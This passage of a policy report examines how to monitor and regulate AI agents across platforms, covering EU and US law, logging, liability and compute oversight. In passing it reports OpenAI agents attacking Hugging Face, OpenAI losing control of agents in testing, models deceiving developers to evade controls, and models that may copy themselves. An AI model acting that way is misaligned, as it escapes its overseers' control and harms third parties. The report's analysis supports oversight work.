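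| How someone gets in | By opening an account | Through a registered broker | Through an account, a direct connection or a user's own browser |
| Who can demand records | The platform; in the EU, also regulators | The SEC and the exchanges | Each platform, from its own users |

Market surveillance depends more on brokers than on software. Ordinary investors can't send orders straight to an exchange, so a regulator can cover everyone by imposing a rule on brokers, who obey because they could lose their registration. Agents in an open ecosystem don't need a broker, so a rule imposed on intermediaries wouldn't cover all of them.

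The largest deployers could play part of that role, since Meta and OpenAI send most of the agent requests that detectors recognise. But an agreement with them would leave out people who set up their own agents without declaring them, which anyone planning a fraud would have good reason to do.

### What a marketplace can copy

The marketplace should report both how much harmful content it removed and how many people or agents that content reached. Suppose it removes 1,000 scam listings one month, after agents have opened them 200,000 times. The next month it removes 3,000 but finds them sooner, after only 20,000 openings, so exposure falls by 90% even though removals triple.

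The marketplace should also publish its decisions in a form that others can check. If it published one line for each restriction, using a fixed list of categories, researchers could recalculate the totals in its reports. Experience with the DSA suggests settling the categories before the first report and keeping few fields optional. The marketplace could also publish the labels and weights from its random samples so that outsiders could recalculate prevalence, though they would have to trust the labels.

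When the marketplace restricts an agent, it should keep the records behind the decision until the time for appeal has passed. If its reviewers restricted 405 agents a day and were right as often as Meta, about 36 of those restrictions would be mistakes. The DSA gives users at least six months to complain, but the marketplace's storage plan deletes most content after 30 days. If a customer complained in the third month, there would be no evidence to review, the same problem the Appeals Centre had.

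Designers should set the rules on personal data before they build any software. CAT's customer code lets investigators connect a person's acts without storing a name beside them. If CAT's designers had started with the code and left names with the brokers, they would have avoided years of exemptions and deletions. They would still have had to decide who could request a name and how quickly the broker must answer.

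### Whether moderation is the wrong model

Social networks are arguably a misleading guide for monitoring agents. A moderator can judge most posts by reading them, but a £400 payment looks the same whether or not the principal allowed it. Taking down a post also prevents further harm, whereas the money from a fraudulent payment may already be gone. A marketplace that copied Facebook might spend most of its budget on software that reads text. That software would miss sellers' agents that match prices without exchanging messages, as some did in Anthropic's experiment.

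This is a strong objection to copying the detectors, but a weaker one to copying the sampling and the appeals, because neither depends on the harm being in the text. Reviewers can compare a random sample of payments with the permissions behind them, much as Meta's reviewers compare a sample of views with its rules. Social networks also have to deal with fake accounts, which may post nothing objectionable and be detectable only by their behavior.

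The moderation model is harder to reconcile with privacy. Meta's reviewers mostly sample posts that other users have already seen, but a random sample of agents' actions would include medical purchases and private negotiations. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a better guide for privacy because regulators already use it with customer codes instead of names, as the marketplace's reviewers would.

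## What the law asks of platforms and deployers

American law requires brokers to report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, but no law requires the companies behind two agents to keep linked records of what the agents do together. Several laws require AI companies to keep logs or report incidents, though their drafters mostly had one system and one responsible company in mind.

### Duties and dates

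The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. It defines a company that sells an agent under its own name as a "provider". It uses "deployer" only for a person or organisation that uses the agent at work, which this report calls a business user. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of regulated products and systems meant for listed areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring.

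| Rule | Who must do what | Who may see it | Applies from | Reach between two companies' agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and business users of high-risk systems keep automatic logs for at least six months | National authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 | Each company's own log |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems analyse how they perform after sale | National authorities | The same dates | Interactions with other AI systems, "where relevant" |
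| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | National authorities | The same dates | Only where a provider's own system probably caused the harm |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the most capable models test them and report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | August 2025 | Collusion between AI systems is a risk to consider |
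| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | State authorities | January 2027 | None |

A company could comply fully with the EU's logging rules without using a shared trace identifier. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help to identify risks or monitor their operation, but it lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs that a company controls, and data-protection law can change the six-month period for keeping them.

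The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed areas and August 2028 for regulated products. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) attributes the delay largely to late technical standards.

It is often unclear whether an agent is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other documents pointed to such uses. If the Commission keeps this rule, many general assistants could fall under the logging duties.

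The duties on general-purpose models apply further up the supply chain. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet them. It mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents as possible safeguards but doesn't require them. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 companies have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused, but the Act still applies to it.

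### American state laws and official guidance

California's law covers a narrow set of events. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

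Legislators had weakened the bill before passing it, limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The list of what a report must contain covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not logs, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

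California's SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

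Illinois has also passed a law on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic support a federal bill, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November, as Barmann (2026) noted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

The California and New York laws apply to developers of a certain kind or size, whatever their systems are for. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this avoids the EU's classification problem but leaves out smaller companies with highly capable agents.

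Official guidance covers more companies but isn't binding. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access in advance, make named people accountable and monitor the agent while it is in use. NIST, the American standards agency, published a report in March on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. Neither document requires a company to keep or share logs, although a court might consider such guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

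### A loss that two agents cause together

Suppose that in January 2029, when all these duties apply, one company's travel agents reserve rooms on the example marketplace while they compare options. Another company's agents, which set prices for 40 hotels, treat each reservation as a sign of demand and raise prices. An hour later, the travel agents release most of the rooms and reserve others, and the cycle continues all weekend. The hotels lose £10,000 each in bookings, or £400,000 in total.

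Neither travel booking nor hotel pricing is on the EU's high-risk list. But if the travel-booking agent is a general assistant that could also screen job applicants, it might count as high-risk under the draft guidelines. Its provider would then have to keep logs, while the pricing agent's provider would not.

| Record | Whether the law secures it |
|---|---|
| Travel agents' logs | For six months, if the agents count as high-risk |
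| Pricing agents' logs | No |
| Either agent's reasoning | Article 12 doesn't mention it |
| Completed sales on the marketplace | Yes, normally under tax and accounting rules |
| Reservations that the agents released | No |
| Hotels' names and addresses | Yes, under the Digital Services Act's rules on traders, unless the marketplace is small enough to be exempt |
| A link between the two companies' records | No |

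An investigator would have good evidence of the bookings that went through but little evidence of what prevented the others. The released reservations matter most, and only the marketplace has all of them.

Incident reporting probably wouldn't help. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but lost income may not count. Each provider could also reasonably doubt that its agents caused the loss. California's law would not apply because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below its $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

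Authorities can ask a company to preserve evidence after an incident. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's headline, *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, suggests the request was broad. Such a letter can work only if the authorities know whom to write to and the company hasn't already deleted the records.

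### Does the AI Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread across so many parties that nobody sees the whole risk. They argue that the AI Act covers most agents in principle but fits them badly. The Act is designed for risks that a regulator can trace to one product, assess at a fixed time and assign to a known company. But an agent's risks depend on its tools, its permissions and the other agents it meets, all of which can change after sale.

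They find several gaps in the duties themselves. A provider has to design ways for people to oversee a high-risk system, but a business user doesn't clearly have to put them into practice. Companies that make the tools agents use often fall outside the Act's categories. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system has to investigate, but no specific rule requires it to report the results. Injured people can't sue under the Act, though they may be able to use other EU laws.

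The regulator's capacity is also a concern. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work, including promoting AI research. METR had 30 working only on evaluating the risks of agents. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that, as a first step, the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the Act.

The hotel case supports most of this criticism. Pooling reports would not have helped, because neither company would have had to file one. Article 72 is a better starting point, since regulators could interpret it as requiring providers to record which outside agents their own agents dealt with. But it covers only high-risk systems, so extending the requirement to other systems would take new law.

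### Making platforms keep and share records

A law could require platforms to keep records of agents' actions for six months and give them to investigators. The marketplace's log would list every reservation and price change in order, including those made by undeclared agents, and neither company could edit it.

Storage would be cheap. Keeping everything for six months would take

4.2 TB × 183 days ≈ 770 TB,

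or about $15,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. A platform with 10,000 agents would pay about $150. Staff would cost more. If each platform needed one engineer at $150,000 a year to run the system and answer requests, that would come to 15 cents per agent on the marketplace and $15 per agent on the smaller platform.

An exemption for small platforms would solve this but leave out sites like DseWiki. A lighter rule could require small platforms only to preserve existing records when an authority asks.

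Surveillance is a more serious objection, because a government could search these logs for other purposes. The law would therefore have to limit each request to a particular incident and require a court's approval before the government could obtain names.

### Admitting only identified agents

Platforms could instead refuse agents not linked to a responsible person or company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, and says organisations should admit only registered agents. With such a registry, the hotels would know immediately which two companies to contact.

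Most legitimate agents have no verified identity today, so a strict identification rule would shut them out. It would also favour large companies such as Meta and OpenAI, which could comply more easily than smaller deployers. Whoever ran the registry could exclude competitors or unpopular users. A narrower rule could require identification only for payments, public posts and large numbers of reservations, so that agents could still read pages anonymously.

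Identification would not have prevented the hotels' losses, because both companies could have registered their agents properly. It would also miss an agent that works through its user's own browser and whose activity looks like a person's.

### Watching for large self-run deployments

Anyone can download a capable model and run agents without a deployer. Chan and colleagues see compute providers as important partners in overseeing large deployments of this kind. A very large population of agents needs many servers, which most people would have to rent. A law could require cloud companies to verify who rents more than a certain amount of computing power for running AI models, and to be able to shut those servers down. The companies wouldn't have to read the customer's data.

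The difficulty is choosing the threshold. On the marketplace, an agent produces 200 events a day of about 5,000 tokens each, or 1 million tokens. If one server can process 10,000 tokens a second, it can run

10,000 × 86,400 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 860 agents.

The hotel owner's 500 fake reviewers could run on a single server. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover every small business that rents a server for AI, while a threshold of 100 servers would miss anyone running fewer than 86,000 agents.

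This duty would therefore suit only very large deployments. Operators could still avoid it by splitting their agents among several cloud companies, buying their own hardware or renting abroad. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to data centres, which would make it harder to control agents through rented hardware. A reporting duty would also give cloud companies more information about their customers, some of whom compete with them in selling agents.

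### A common incident channel

The hotels, the marketplace and the two agent companies could all report to one body, which would give their reports a shared case number. After the attack on Hugging Face, the two companies worked out what had happened once they compared evidence. Reporting to one body could start that comparison even when the companies don't know about each other.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell and colleagues draw on fields such as aviation and healthcare, where formal systems collect detailed reports of accidents and near-misses. Existing AI incident databases are voluntary and rely largely on public information, so they usually lack evidence such as an agent's reasoning. A reporting channel for agent incidents should also accept what the OECD calls hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. OpenAI's discovery of the message board in June would have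 qualified as a hazard.

Companies may hesitate to report incidents if their reports can be used against them. In its case against OpenAI, California cites the company's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Aviation regulators reduce this fear by offering limited protection from penalties to people who report promptly. Similar protection could work for AI companies if it covered the act of reporting but left victims free to sue over the harm. The reporting channel would also need enough staff to investigate the reports.

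### Relying on liability

Lawmakers could also leave existing duties unchanged and let courts decide who pays for harm. Companies that expect to pay have a reason to find the cheapest precautions, and they know their own systems better than a regulator does. They would also want good records to show that someone else was at fault.

Existing law can apply to automated systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues argue that a company can't escape liability merely because its agent was unpredictable, since liability depends on whether the company could foresee that kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen.

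The hotels would still have to prove what happened. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 of computing credits to reconstruct one attack, whereas each hotel lost only £10,000. The hotels could sue together, but the companies might already have legally deleted the evidence. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was not careless, so the hotels would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to show which agent caused the loss. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

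California's suit against OpenAI is the first major test of liability for the July attack. The state filed it on 16 November 2026 under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened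 its safeguards.

This case is easier than the hotels' because everyone knows whose agents attacked Hugging Face, and the plaintiff is a state that can demand documents. Even so, the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is California's account, and no court has ruled on it. A win for California would give developers a strong reason to monitor their tests and keep proof that they did, but it would not settle how to divide responsibility between two companies.

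Liability for agents would be more useful if a court could presume fault when a company can't produce a record the law required it to keep. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, a court can similarly presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the hotels could not use it for lost bookings. The rule for agents should apply only to records of consequential acts, such as payments and reservations, so that it doesn't punish companies for protecting their users' privacy.
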